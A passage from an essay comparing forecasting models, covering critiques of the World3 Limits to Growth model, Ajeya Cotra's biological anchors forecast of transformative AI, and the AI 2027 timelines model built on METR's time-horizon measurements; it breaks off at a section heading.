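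This argument is valid and does not need a computer, but it assumes that the limits stay fixed, that growth continues at full speed until it hits them, and that nobody acts on an early warning. Each of these assumptions can fail. A mining company that expects shortages can hold back ore to sell later, which raises the price today and encourages customers to use less. Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate*, an essay written four years after the book, faulted the team for neglecting this role of prices. The team had not overlooked prices entirely. In a separate model by William Behrens, one of the book's authors, rising costs led users to replace chromium in 60% of its original uses by the time mining stopped. In World3 itself, scarcity mainly raises the capital cost of extraction.

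### Nordhaus and the missing data

William Nordhaus, whose later estimate of climate damage Funtowicz and Ravetz criticised, published the best-known early attack, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", in 1973. The paper criticised Forrester's World2. Nordhaus counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships in the model and complained that none came from data or empirical studies. He also disputed Forrester's link between population growth and living standards, and showed that modest changes to the assumptions about population, technology and substitution gave a far more hopeful future. Without an accurate model, Nordhaus wrote, there was no assurance that system dynamics was better than ordinary judgement, and the main result was "a spurious and misleading precision".

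Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had taken single relationships out of the model and compared them with real-world statistics, which also reflect changes in everything else. This is a fair point about method, though it doesn't make up for the missing data. A model can include a link through which more food raises births and still show birth rates falling as countries grow rich, if other links outweigh it.

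The complaint about population does not apply to the later model, World3. There, the desired number of children falls as income rises, a relationship the team supported with birth rates and family-planning surveys from many countries. The complaint about data does apply in part, most clearly to the pollution curve. Meadows and colleagues accepted that their information was incomplete. They argued, however, that politicians were already making decisions from equally incomplete information and unstated intuitions, and that a written model at least lets others inspect each assumption.

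Nordhaus's objection about technology applies to World3 almost unchanged. In the runs that test new technologies, each improvement is introduced once, as a single step, while population and capital can keep compounding.

### Models of Doom

Thirteen researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit tested that asymmetry. They met Dennis and Donella Meadows in July 1972, received the technical reports behind the book, and published a long critique the following year, titled *Models of Doom* in an edition for readers abroad. They let technology improve continuously instead of in single steps, so that usable resources, pollution control and farm yields also grew exponentially. They reported that this had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes which the model otherwise predicts".

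The depletion formula shows how such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose that output grows by 4% a year and the world starts with enough material for 250 years at the current rate of use. If the material needed per unit of output falls by 2% a year, the stock lasts about 90 years. If it falls by 4%, total use stays constant and the stock lasts 250 years. If it falls by 4.4%, use shrinks each year and the stock never runs out, because total future use never exceeds the initial stock. The outcome depends mostly on whether output grows faster than the material needed per unit falls.

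In a reply in the same volume, the MIT team objected that the Sussex group treated technology as free, purely beneficial and unlimited, when in reality it costs money, has side effects and arrives late and unevenly. They pointed out that a model with exponentially improving technology will naturally show that exponential growth can continue. They also denied having left technology out. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update*, which MacNeil quotes, explains that World3 included better medicine, birth control, farming and resource discovery from the start. The team made recycling and pollution control optional, switched on in a chosen year, because they did not believe that markets would deliver them automatically.

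Each side had correctly identified the assumption that produced the other's result. Neither simulation could show whether technology will improve quickly enough, for long enough and in every sector that matters. Past progress is evidence that it might, but projecting a trend in efficiency is extrapolation, just as projecting a trend in consumption is. MacNeil argues that the Sussex group held the MIT team to a strict standard of evidence but did not apply that standard to its own faith in innovation.

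The Sussex group also ran the simulation backwards from 1900. It produced a much larger population in the late nineteenth century, implying a collapse before 1900 that never happened. This is a poor test, because running a model backwards can magnify small errors. If nature absorbs a pollutant with a time constant of two years, an error in the starting amount soon becomes negligible in a forward run, but becomes about 22,000 times larger over twenty years in a backward run. A sound model of any process that settles down can therefore give absurd results in reverse. World3 did pass an ordinary backcast, run forward from 1900 to 1970, although World3's modellers knew the historical record when they chose the parameters.

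### What a change of ten per cent can do

Meadows and colleagues wrote that even fairly large errors in their parameters would generally change only the timing of events and not the kind of behaviour, so the feedback structure mattered much more than the numbers. Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) challenged this in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*. Duplessix explains in *Validity and Robustness of System Dynamics Global Models* (2021) that they altered the outcome qualitatively by changing certain parameters by only 10%. In their best-known test, 10% changes to three industrial parameters, made in 1975, averted the collapse.

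The three parameters, with their World3 values, were the capital needed to produce a unit of output (3), the lifetime of that capital (14 years) and the share of output that people consume (43%). If farming and services take another 22% of output, 35% is left for new industrial capital, and industry grows by 0.35/3 − 1/14, or about 4.5% a year. If each of the three parameters is 10% less favourable to growth, the rate falls to 0.307/3.3 − 1/12.6, or about 1.4% a year. Growth is the small difference between two larger numbers, investment and wear, so modest changes in each can remove most of it. At 1.4%, industry doubles about twice in a century instead of six or seven times, and may not reach any limit before the simulation ends in 2100.

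The 1972 book already contains the team's best answer to this. A lower growth rate delays a collision with a fixed limit, and the team recommended slowing growth. If the altered parameters represent a decision to invest less, the test supports that policy. But the same parameters describe how the economy works, and nobody knew them to within 10%. If they are read that way, the world might avoid collapse this century without a change of policy, which undermines the claim that the result did not depend on exact numbers.

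Later work gives some support to each side. In Monte Carlo simulations with random errors in World3's inputs, the standard deviation of population was 43% of its average, but the general trends remained predictable. Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti say in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* (2021) that early studies, particularly Vermeulen and De Jongh's, reached some incorrect conclusions because they examined the inputs too generically.

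### The caveats and the public conclusion

Meadows and colleagues repeatedly warned readers that the graphs were not exact predictions, and they left out the vertical scales and made the dates deliberately vague. Later in the book they said that none of the outputs was a prediction at all. They expected people's behaviour to change once incomes and population began to fall, but they had not tried to model those changes. They therefore wrote that the model was valid, if at all, only up to the point in each graph where growth ends and collapse begins.

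*The Limits to Growth* opens with much bolder conclusions. It says that if present trends continued, the planet would reach its limits within a hundred years, and "the most probable result" would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". The forecast is conditional on present trends, but "most probable" is still a claim about likelihood, and the team had not assigned probabilities to their runs. The decline also falls in the part of the graphs for which they disclaimed validity. Here the model served as rhetorical scaffolding, giving authority to a statement that the team said the model could not support.

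The counterfactual test gives a mixed result. *The Limits to Growth* said that others had reached similar conclusions over several decades, and that revisions to the model were not expected to change its own. The belief that material growth must end on a finite planet clearly did not depend on World3. The simulation contributed more to the claims that removing one limit would lead to another and that growth would end in a crash instead of levelling off. If the runs had levelled off smoothly, the book would have had little basis for warning of a crash.

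The launch drew attention to the computer. In March 1972 the Club of Rome presented the book to 250 officials, environmentalists and other opinion makers at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. According to MasterResource, a blog hostile to the book, Dennis Meadows pointed to computer-generated graphs on the walls. Press agents promoted the work as a computer's rediscovery of the laws of nature. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After ‘Limits to Growth,’ the Earth Betters the Experts* observed that prophecies of doom were as old as the Bible, but that Jeremiah had not been "digitized".

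People could not check the work behind the graphs until 1974, when the team published the full technical account, and by then the message had spread. The Nation's *‘The Limits to Growth’* puts total sales at 12 million copies in 37 languages, and reports that many readers already felt the world was heading in the wrong direction and thought the book proved it scientifically. Nordhaus (1992) attributed the book's eager audience to worries about population and pollution and, after 1973, to rising oil prices and slowing growth. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by the RAND Corporation, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model.

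### The prediction the book did not make

Critics have claimed that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the world would run out of major resources by 2000. The claim comes from a table of minerals and fuels. For each one, *The Limits to Growth* calculated how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing at the rate at the time, with results including 9 years for gold, 20 for oil and 21 for copper. The journalist Ronald Bailey and others added these figures to 1972 and reported that the book had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992.

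The table's next column relaxes one of its two assumptions. With five times the known reserves, gold lasts 29 years, oil 50 and copper 48. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow with exploration, higher prices and better technology. Meadows and colleagues said that actual availability would depend on factors much more complicated than either column could express. They forecast that most important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially. In the standard run, nothing runs out by 2000, and collapse comes in the twenty-first century. William Page of the Sussex group, who read the book more carefully than many later critics, wrote that it was meant to show the possible consequences of present trends, not to predict the future.

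*The Limits to Growth* made this mistake easy. It described the shorter figure as "the probable lifetime of each resource" if growth in consumption continued, and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. A reader who remembered the table but forgot the conditions would naturally take these figures for forecasts. The term "collapse" is also easy to misunderstand. Herrington (2022) explains that it means later generations would be significantly worse off than earlier ones, not that humans would go extinct.

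### Fifty years of data

Turner (2008) compared historical data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original scenarios. The data fitted the standard run better than the comprehensive technology scenario or the one in which society deliberately stabilised itself. Because the standard run ends in collapse, many people took the result as evidence that the world was heading for collapse.

Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison shows why that conclusion was premature. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) describes how Herrington used an updated World3 and more recent data to compare the world with four scenarios. The standard run was no longer among the two closest. One of those two assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes rapid technological progress, and growth stops and output declines, but without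 a collapse. The stabilised world fitted least well, although the differences were often small. Herrington also noted that the four scenarios diverge much more after 2020 than before.

Collapse and non-collapse runs look alike before the turning point because the assumptions that distinguish them have had little effect yet. In World3, resource extraction takes about 5% of industrial capital until about 40% of the original resources are gone, after which its share climbs steeply. Until then, runs with the standard resource stock and runs with twice as much have almost identical populations, harvests and factories. They differ in the fraction of resources remaining, which nobody can measure without knowing the original total. A good match during the growth phase therefore shows only that the model reproduces growth, which simpler models can also do. The backcast of the AI 2027 timelines model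 has a similar problem.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the parameters of the 2005 version of World3 until its output matched the data more closely. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. This answers critics who blame the collapse on outdated numbers. But Nebel and colleagues fitted the parameters to decades of growth and kept the equations, so the timing and steepness of the fall still come from relationships in the equations that those decades barely tested. Observations from the 2030s and 2040s could distinguish between the scenarios. Until then, researchers can learn more by measuring the disputed relationships, such as whether the material needed per unit of output is falling as fast as output is rising.

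## Biological anchors: many visible guesses and one decisive one

Decisive evidence about World3 may not arrive until the 2040s, but researchers had measured several of the main inputs to Ajeya Cotra's AI forecast within six years of its release. The forecast, a draft of more than 200 pages that Cotra posted in September 2020, gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. That date is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that current opinion on when human-level AI will arrive ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

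Cotra asked in which year somebody might be able to afford the computation needed to train a single transformative model, rather than trying to predict scientific discoveries. Developers train a model by running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting it as they go, so the cost depends on how many arithmetic operations the computers perform. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives several reasons for treating computation as the bottleneck. One is that many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power. Another is that computation is easier to measure than ideas, which have no standard unit.

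This let Cotra first estimate how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods, and then estimate when that many operations would become affordable.

### Six guesses at the computation needed

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need, so Cotra turned to the human brain, the one example of general intelligence we have. Cotra counted the computation that went into "training" a brain in six ways, called them anchors, and gave each a weight.

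| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with seconds to minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model, with minutes to days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
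| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model, with days to decades per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of operations. Cotra thought the lifetime figure was probably far too low because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and because the figure implied a good chance that AI systems of 2020 were already large enough to be transformative. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

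The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight and take more steps to calculate. Cotra began with an estimate of how many operations a brain performs each second. She multiplied it by ten in case artificial networks are less efficient, as Holden Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). She then used existing networks to estimate how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a network of that speed would have, and published trends to estimate how many examples it would need. The remaining unknown is how much experience each example takes. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

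Someone labelling photographs finds out within a second whether a label was right, but someone running a research programme may wait years. If each lesson takes a thousand times as long, training takes about a thousand times as much computation. But many long tasks break down into short ones. In Karnofsky's example, a model could write an essay by repeatedly producing a good next sentence, without practising on whole essays. Nobody knew how far this would work for science or management, so Cotra let the horizon, the length of each lesson, range from one second to a billion seconds, about 32 years. She considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

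Adding the weights from the top of the table puts the halfway point in the medium-horizon row, at very roughly 10³⁵ operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³. Developers therefore had to increase training compute by a factor of about a trillion.

### Three trends and a date

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest single training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP, a share comparable to the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

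A rough version of Cotra's forecast needs little more than effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In 2025, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁶ operations at her prices. Each year the budget then grows 1.41-fold, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computation, and algorithms become 1.26 times as efficient, assuming their efficiency doubles every three years. Effective compute therefore grows about 2.4-fold a year. In the early 2040s, spending reaches its ceiling and can then grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, which slows the growth of effective compute to 1.7-fold a year. Effective compute reaches 10³⁵ in about 2051.

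Cotra's full model spreads its estimate of the requirement over all the anchors and gives a probability for every year, including about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra was just as careful when she released the draft. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she wrote that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to circulate only the key graphs. Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that Open Philanthropy called the document "informal". But a date is much easier to pass on than a 200-page report, and by 2022, according to Epoch AI, people were already using the results in AI governance work, although few had probably read the whole draft. One early commenter on the announcement compared the framework to climate models and argued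 that everyone should base their forecasts on variations of it.

The forecast does fairly well on the counterfactual test. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the model's results were close to her overall view in 2020 because other ways of thinking about the question gave her little reason to depart from them. When she revised the inputs in 2022, her median moved to 2040. Some of the revision was a simple update to the cost of computation. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers were keeping their chips busier. Together, these changes meant that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation, which in the rough calculation brings the date forward by about four years. Cotra evidently relied on the model, but it is harder to judge how well its inputs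 supported the date.

### Whether a brain can date a machine

The best-known critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who published an essay against the whole approach in late 2021. He argued that evolution found the human brain by blind trial and error while engineers use insight, so we can infer almost nothing about the computation engineers will need from the amount evolution used, unless somebody can show a connection. He also expected AI to arrive through a change of method that could not be expressed as a steady gain in the efficiency of existing methods. Astral Codex Ten compares this to aviation, where nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, even with a larger budget, but many people could in 1920.

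Yudkowsky added that people had tried such estimates before and they had never worked. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page about the debate, paraphrases him as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate putting AI thirty years away. The same page includes the reply that Cotra's method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. If so, the predicted date does not get later as time passes, though it could still be wrong.

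He also thought that Cotra's thoroughness could do harm, a criticism close to a charge of rhetorical scaffolding. He argued that readers who work through a long, careful report full of alternative calculations will probably give its conclusion more authority, even if the right response to so much uncertainty is to throw the calculation away.

Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had argued that if developers could afford to build transformative AI by some date just by scaling up the methods of 2020, then it should probably arrive by about that date, since researchers might well find a cheaper method first. She had not claimed that developers would actually build it this crude way. In a separate post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding,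 not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but said the method was still useful. He added that the model gave people who expected AI sooner for unrelated reasons no reason to change their minds.

This is a reasonable defence of the evolution anchor. If a process as wasteful as natural selection produced intelligence with 10⁴¹ operations, engineers could plausibly do the same with that many. But an upper bound is useful only if it is low enough to affect the forecast. A reader of Karnofsky's reply asked whether anything in the argument would change if the figure for evolution were 10⁶⁰, since nobody will perform either number of operations soon. The published figures suggest that the reader had a point. Epoch AI gives 10⁴¹ and Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference, and neither argument would have to change if the other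 figure were right.

Others answered that an upper bound on the computation needed is informative even if nobody can reach it. If a hundred times today's computation would certainly be enough, then ten times may be enough after a few more years of research, so even someone who is sure nobody will ever reach a hundred should move their forecast earlier. This argument works for a factor of ten, which programmers often save by improving an algorithm. It is much weaker for a factor of ten billion, because a saving that large usually comes from a completely different algorithm, whose computing needs have little to do with the original's.

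In a 2022 review that won a prize in a contest for criticism of the effective altruism movement, Jennifer Lin questioned whether evolution provides an upper limit on the computing power needed for general intelligence. To repeat evolution's search, developers would also need a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a set. Lin also gave reasons to doubt that the designs of 2022 would scale up to general intelligence. If she is right, developers could need more computing power than the evolution anchor estimates.

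Karnofsky's defence also doesn't fit how people used the forecast. A ceiling supports a statement such as "probably by 2100", to which the model gave 78%. The headline claim was a median of 2050, which is an attempt to pinpoint a date. To get from a ceiling to a median, Cotra needed the weights on the anchors and the three trends, the parts of the model that the argument about evolution justifies least.

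### Looking for the input that mattered

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist focused on the trends rather than the brain, arguing that the elaborate model rested on a single assumption, that Moore's Law would continue. Moore's Law is the long-standing pattern in which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the name for the falling price of computation in general. If that price falls for long enough, any amount of computation becomes affordable, even enough to simulate evolution.

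The rough calculation partly supports him. If the price of computation had stopped falling in 2025 and everything else had gone as Cotra assumed, effective compute would reach 10³⁵ in the late 2070s at the earliest, instead of about 2051. But other inputs can also move the date by a decade or more, so the forecast doesn't depend on this assumption alone. Astral Codex Ten replies that continued progress in chips was one background assumption among many, and that developers now seem likely to reach human-level AI before that assumption fails.

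Nostalgebraist's more important objection, made almost in passing, was that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Her forecast of algorithmic progress rested mostly on one paper about programs that classify images, and she had written that it was the one of the model's four main components she had "spent the least time thinking about".

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also had a colleague's summary of an older study of six other fields, with halving times between 13 and 36 months. She suspected that both sources would overstate progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a model that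 does not exist yet, and such a model may need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, and said there was "massive room for judgment" in whether to do so at all.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, judged the model overconfident because Cotra gave the computation requirement a very wide distribution but entered the halving times for price and algorithms as point estimates. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. In the rough calculation, which ignores her limits on algorithmic gains, the central date is 2052 if algorithms take three and a half years to double in efficiency, 2046 if they take two years, and 2042 if they take the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured. If efficiency triples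 every year, the central date is 2036. A distribution wide enough to include all of these rates would have given much more probability to early dates, and a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown that this neglected input deserved more work.

Cotra provided a spreadsheet and an interactive version so that readers could change the inputs, but one published attempt shows how doing so can mislead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Rose Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and the largest training budget to double only every 8.4 years, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Even their most aggressive answers gave about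 2065.

By 2023, the superforecasters had already clearly underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy and how much the largest training run of 2024 would cost. They predicted faster progress than Cotra only in algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, but the question they answered covered only image classifiers. Hadshar found that the forecasts for spending and the price of computation together accounted for most of the difference in the results, spending more so than price, and that slowing the algorithmic figure again barely mattered. She did not test efficiency tripling every year, so her analysis does not show how much algorithmic progress would matter at that rate.

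With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave 3.75%. They defined transformative AI by economic growth of more than 15% in a year, which explains some of the gap, but most of them probably also did not accept the structure of Cotra's model or her estimates of the computation needed.

### What the measurements showed

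In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published an extended version of the model. Cotra had treated AI progress as something that people pay for. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do some research work speed up further progress. He estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that counting the research done by these intermediate systems makes the forecast earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

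In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against measurements Epoch AI had made since the forecasts came out. Astral Codex Ten applies most of his findings to Cotra as well, and concludes that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while the two forecasters had expected 3.6-fold. Both were reasonably close on spending and chip prices, but neither allowed for companies training their models for longer. Their estimates for algorithms were far too low. They expected efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports a threefold yearly gain. Later research suggests why image classifiers misled Cotra. Progress can be ten times slower on an easy task than on a hard one, because researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet was easy by the standards of frontier AI.

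A difference in growth rates matters so much because it compounds. At a steady annual growth factor *g*, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years, and a tenfold error in the requirement changes the date by 1 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Change from a tenfold error in the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold (Cotra's inputs from 2025) | 31.6 years | 2.6 years |
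| 3.6-fold (expected, according to Astral Codex Ten) | 21.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 8.3-fold (as above, with measured algorithmic progress) | 13.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 11.7 years | 1.0 year |

Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth at the expected rate of 3.6 times a year would reach the central requirement in about 2042, and growth at the measured rate would reach it in about 2032. Replacing only the expected algorithmic figure with the measured one would bring the 2042 date forward by more than eight years. The true requirement would have to be several hundred thousand times smaller than Cotra's estimate to bring that date forward by ten years at the expected rate.

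The 3.6 may be a slip, because Astral Codex Ten gives the same figure for the measured growth in physical computation, and Cotra's own inputs from 2025 multiply to only about 2.4. Davidson's original model had a similar rate, about 2.5. If 2.4 is the right starting point, Cotra's error is larger and algorithms explain less of it. Correcting only algorithmic progress cuts the 31.6 years to about 16. Correcting only the growth of physical computation cuts it to about 18, because Cotra had expected the rapid rise in spending to slow after 2025. Algorithmic progress is still the largest single error, but by a much narrower margin.

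The anchors also deserved the critics' attention. The short-horizon and long-horizon estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, which takes nine years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth, almost as large an effect as the error in the growth rate. Crox's changes to Davidson's model also show how much the estimate of required computation matters. Entering Epoch's growth figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do a few per cent of the work of AI research, so he cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². That change alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. After he allowed for a slowdown in investment and research, his average across scenarios was 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes the whole shift to the growth figures, but Crox attributed about half of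 it to them.

The requirement itself is still unknown. Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already complete most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But those results measure the time horizon, the length of task a trained AI can complete, whereas Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience each lesson takes during training. As Karnofsky's essay example suggests, a model could learn from short lessons and still manage long tasks. At the measured rate, effective compute had reached about 10²⁹ by 2026. It had passed the lifetime anchor without AI changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but was still a thousandth of the short-horizon estimate.

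Unlike the other guesses, algorithmic progress was something researchers could have studied at the time. Existing research in 2020 could not have settled how long the training tasks must be to produce an AI scientist. But by December 2022, Epoch AI had used historical data to estimate that the computation needed for a given result was halving about every nine months. In the rough calculation, that estimate alone would have moved the central date from 2051 to about 2038.

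### A headline that erred late

Yudkowsky and Cotra's dispute over whether we can learn anything about AI from brains drew far more attention than a halving time taken mainly from one paper. The outcome doesn't clearly vindicate either of them. In Alexander's judgement, the change of method that Yudkowsky expected had not come by early 2026, and progress still depended largely on scale, as Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky was more accurate about timing. He had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 either because existing methods would pay off quickly or because researchers would look for better ones, and the first now seems to be happening. The anchors also mattered less than their strangeness suggested. The extreme ones roughly cancel out, and Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Alexander could not tell whether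 that was good design or luck.

Cotra was candid about the draft's weakest input, so any rhetorical scaffolding came from how people repeated the conclusion. Much of the support for the 2050 date came from an adjustment that Cotra had invited readers to change, but someone who had heard about the worms, the genome and the date would reasonably have assumed that the detailed work on biology supported it.

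The headline date was probably too late, the opposite of the alarmism people usually suspect in forecasters. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score the date yet, but the measured inputs suggest one well before 2050. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Several of Cotra's choices had pushed the headline date later, including the slower algorithmic progress she assumed and the 10% probability she set aside for a requirement above every anchor.

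Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that, intellectually, he thought the model's date was more likely to be too late than too early. He kept his own forecast close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the conservative side. By the counterfactual test, that preference helped to set his date, and the date's closeness to the model's made it look better supported than it was on his own reading of the evidence. A late date is conservative for someone trying not to make a startling claim, but it is the riskier assumption for someone deciding how soon to prepare. The model's flaws gave no reason to assume that the true date was even later.

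## The AI 2027 timelines model: how the shape of a curve fixes the date

In 2020 nobody could measure how close AI systems were to doing a researcher's work, so Cotra reasoned from how much computation a brain might need. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a scale on which leading models' scores had risen steadily since 2019. The AI Futures Project's timelines model, released the following month, extends this trend to the point where AI can replace the programmers at an AI company. The date it gives depends heavily on whether progress continues at a constant rate or keeps accelerating, and the data could not show which.

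### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks from software engineering and AI research and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files took three seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. They had each AI system attempt each task about eight times.

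AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, so the system succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, which makes *h* the system's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may need only minutes for each.

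GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same pace. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)*, AI can do a task 80% of the time about 14 months after it can do it half the time. The AI 2027 model uses the 80% horizon.

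A time horizon depends on whose work METR times. On a handful of problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. AI systems also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though they improved on these about as fast as on the others.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models' 50% horizons passed through much of that easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain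 part of the faster growth that METR measured in 2024. The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

### Extending the trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human engineer, using 5% of its computing power.

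In the simpler of their two methods, the AI 2027 forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend to the level at which they thought an AI could do all of a company's coding. They then added time for making that AI fast and cheap, and subtracted a little because companies use new models internally before releasing them. A Monte Carlo simulation drew most of the inputs from probability distributions.

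| Input | Central value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Change in each later doubling time, in superexponential runs | 10% shorter | None |
| Horizon needed, according to Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Horizon needed, according to Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
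| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Companies' internal lead over public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The 15 minutes is METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's seven-month figure for the trend since 2019 and shorter, less certain estimates based on recent models.

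The two horizon thresholds, 1.5 months and 10 years, are in working time, so they equal about 250 and 20,000 hours, a factor of 80 apart. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could probably automate its coding. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were unfamiliar with the code. Jurkovic noted that the human testers scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might not need a very long one.

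The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. Every doubling takes 4.5 months if growth is exponential, but each takes less time than the one before if growth is superexponential. Lifland gave each of these shapes a 45% probability, Jurkovic gave the exponential 50% and the superexponential 40%, and both left 10% for growth that slows down.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

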